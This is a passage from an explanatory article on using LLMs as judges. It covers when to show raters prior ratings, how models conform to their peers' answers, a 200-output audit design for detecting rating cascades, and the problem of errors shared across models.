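This suggests that reasoning should help LLM judges most with code and calculations, and less with style or taste. Reasoning also takes much more compute, since the models could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason, compared with one for an immediate multiple-choice answer.

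### When to show prior ratings

There is a strong case for letting raters see earlier verdicts. An earlier rater may have tested the output or know the field, and Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human experts much more often when Preiss and Yang showed it the experts' scores. Prior ratings can also save effort by directing attention to disputed outputs, and a scored example can help a judge use the scale consistently. Most importantly, earlier verdicts can expose mistakes. On SimpleQA, models corrected 94.3% of their wrong answers when their peers unanimously gave the right one, and a judge working alone would have had no reason to revise them.

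Whether seeing peers' answers makes a single rater more accurate depends on how often the peers are right when they disagree with it. In Hussain and Nielbo's figures for MMLU, models gave up about 25% of their right answers when unanimous peers were wrong and corrected about 60% of their wrong answers when they were right. By a rough calculation that leaves out cases where both sides are wrong, showing a model its peers' unanimous answer improves accuracy on MMLU if the peers are right in more than about 30% of disagreements. The threshold is about 46% on GPQA and 47% on SimpleQA.

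By the same arithmetic, an instruction to resist peers can achieve little. On MMLU, telling models to reconsider the question works better than either hiding the peers' answers or showing them without the instruction only if the peers are right in 28–34% of disagreements. Even then, it gains at most about one right answer per hundred disagreements.

A rater that copies an earlier verdict adds no evidence to the tally, even if the verdict is correct. Showing prior ratings is worth the loss of independence when they contain information the next rater lacks and that rater's verdict will replace them. This applies to a final reviewer reading a screening report, but not to twenty judges whose votes will be added up.

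Software can also use earlier votes without showing them to anyone. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether 448 claims from a fact-checking site were true. In one arrangement, a formula combined a central agent's verdict with those of the other six, weighted by confidence. As the central agent, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time when the formula used only its own verdict, 82% when its verdict had three times the weight of each peer's, and 71% when it read the others' views without the formula. The order was the same for the other two models, but the standard errors were as large as nine points, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

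### An audit with 200 outputs

An owner who wants to know whether a pipeline has a cascade problem can adapt the design used by Hashemi and colleagues. Suppose raters approve or reject each output and normally see a running tally. The owner takes 200 recent outputs, keeps them fixed, and collects 200 ratings of each:

| Group | Ratings per output | What raters see |
|---|---|---|
| Independent group | 40 | No prior ratings |
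| Four ordinary influence worlds | 20 in each | That world's tally, starting from zero |
| Four seeded influence worlds | 20 in each | That world's tally, starting with one false vote |

This takes 40,000 ratings, or $400 if each costs one cent. Software should assign raters to the groups at random, with the same mix of models and prompts in each group, and shuffle their order for every output. Each rating needs a fresh conversation. Every output starts with a false approval in two of the four seeded worlds, chosen at random, and a false rejection in the other two. These false votes appear in the tally but don't count in the results.

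To measure divergence, the owner compares approval in the ordinary influence worlds with approval in the independent group. The formula used for songs compares only each item's share of all approvals. If the tally raised every output's approval rate from 40% to 60%, the shares would stay the same and the formula would give zero. The audit should therefore also compare approval rates and count how many final decisions change.

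To measure unpredictability, the owner compares each output's approval rates between the ordinary worlds. If half of all raters would approve an output, two independent groups of twenty will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Splitting the independent group at random, as in the song experiment, shows how much chance divergence to expect for the actual outputs.

To test for self-correction, the owner checks whether the last ten ratings in each world follow the independent ranking more closely than the first ten do. The seeded worlds are a cleaner test because the same output starts with a false approval in some and a false rejection in others, so any consistent gap in later approval must come from the false vote. With 200 outputs, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap at the first real rating. Averaging over several ratings would let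 it detect smaller gaps.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Divergence and unpredictability near chance, no gap from false votes | The tally has little effect on these outputs |
| High divergence, unpredictability near chance | The tally pushes every run the same way, perhaps by enlarging a shared preference |
| High divergence and high unpredictability | Early luck affects which outputs win |
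| A gap that shrinks by the last ten ratings | Raters follow early votes, but the effect fades |
| A gap that persists or grows | Early votes have lasting effects, and the owner should hide or delay the tally |

Comparing the seeded worlds with the ordinary ones also shows whether false approvals and false rejections have equally strong effects. Muchnik and colleagues found that they did not on the news site they studied.

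The analysis should treat the audit as 200 outputs, not as 40,000 observations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test based on items did not. If the pipeline ranks outputs against one another, the outputs are not independent either, because one output's lead affects the attention another gets. The unit of analysis is then the whole world, so the owner needs to run more worlds.

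Yang and colleagues recommend saving the raw replies, every intermediate verdict, and a record of whether the software could read each reply. If the software counts unreadable replies as rejections, a formatting problem can look like agreement.

None of these measures shows whether the tally makes decisions better or worse. To find out, the owner needs correct verdicts for perhaps 100 of the outputs, from tests or from people who have not seen the ratings. If the influence worlds match those verdicts more often than the independent group does, the tally is making decisions better.

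The audit also needs the correct verdicts to detect correlated error, because a mistake that all the judges share may not cause any divergence or unpredictability. Such errors can be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

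Checking ratings against a hundred correct verdicts can miss rare problems. A shared error that affects 1% of outputs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. Looking for contradictions, for example by asking a judge about both a claim and its opposite, can find some mistakes without correct verdicts. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when models share an error and are consistent about it.

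Twenty ratings may also be too few to show a slow recovery, so the worlds should run as long as the real process does. Because the outputs stay fixed, the audit can't detect changes in what models write after training on the ratings.
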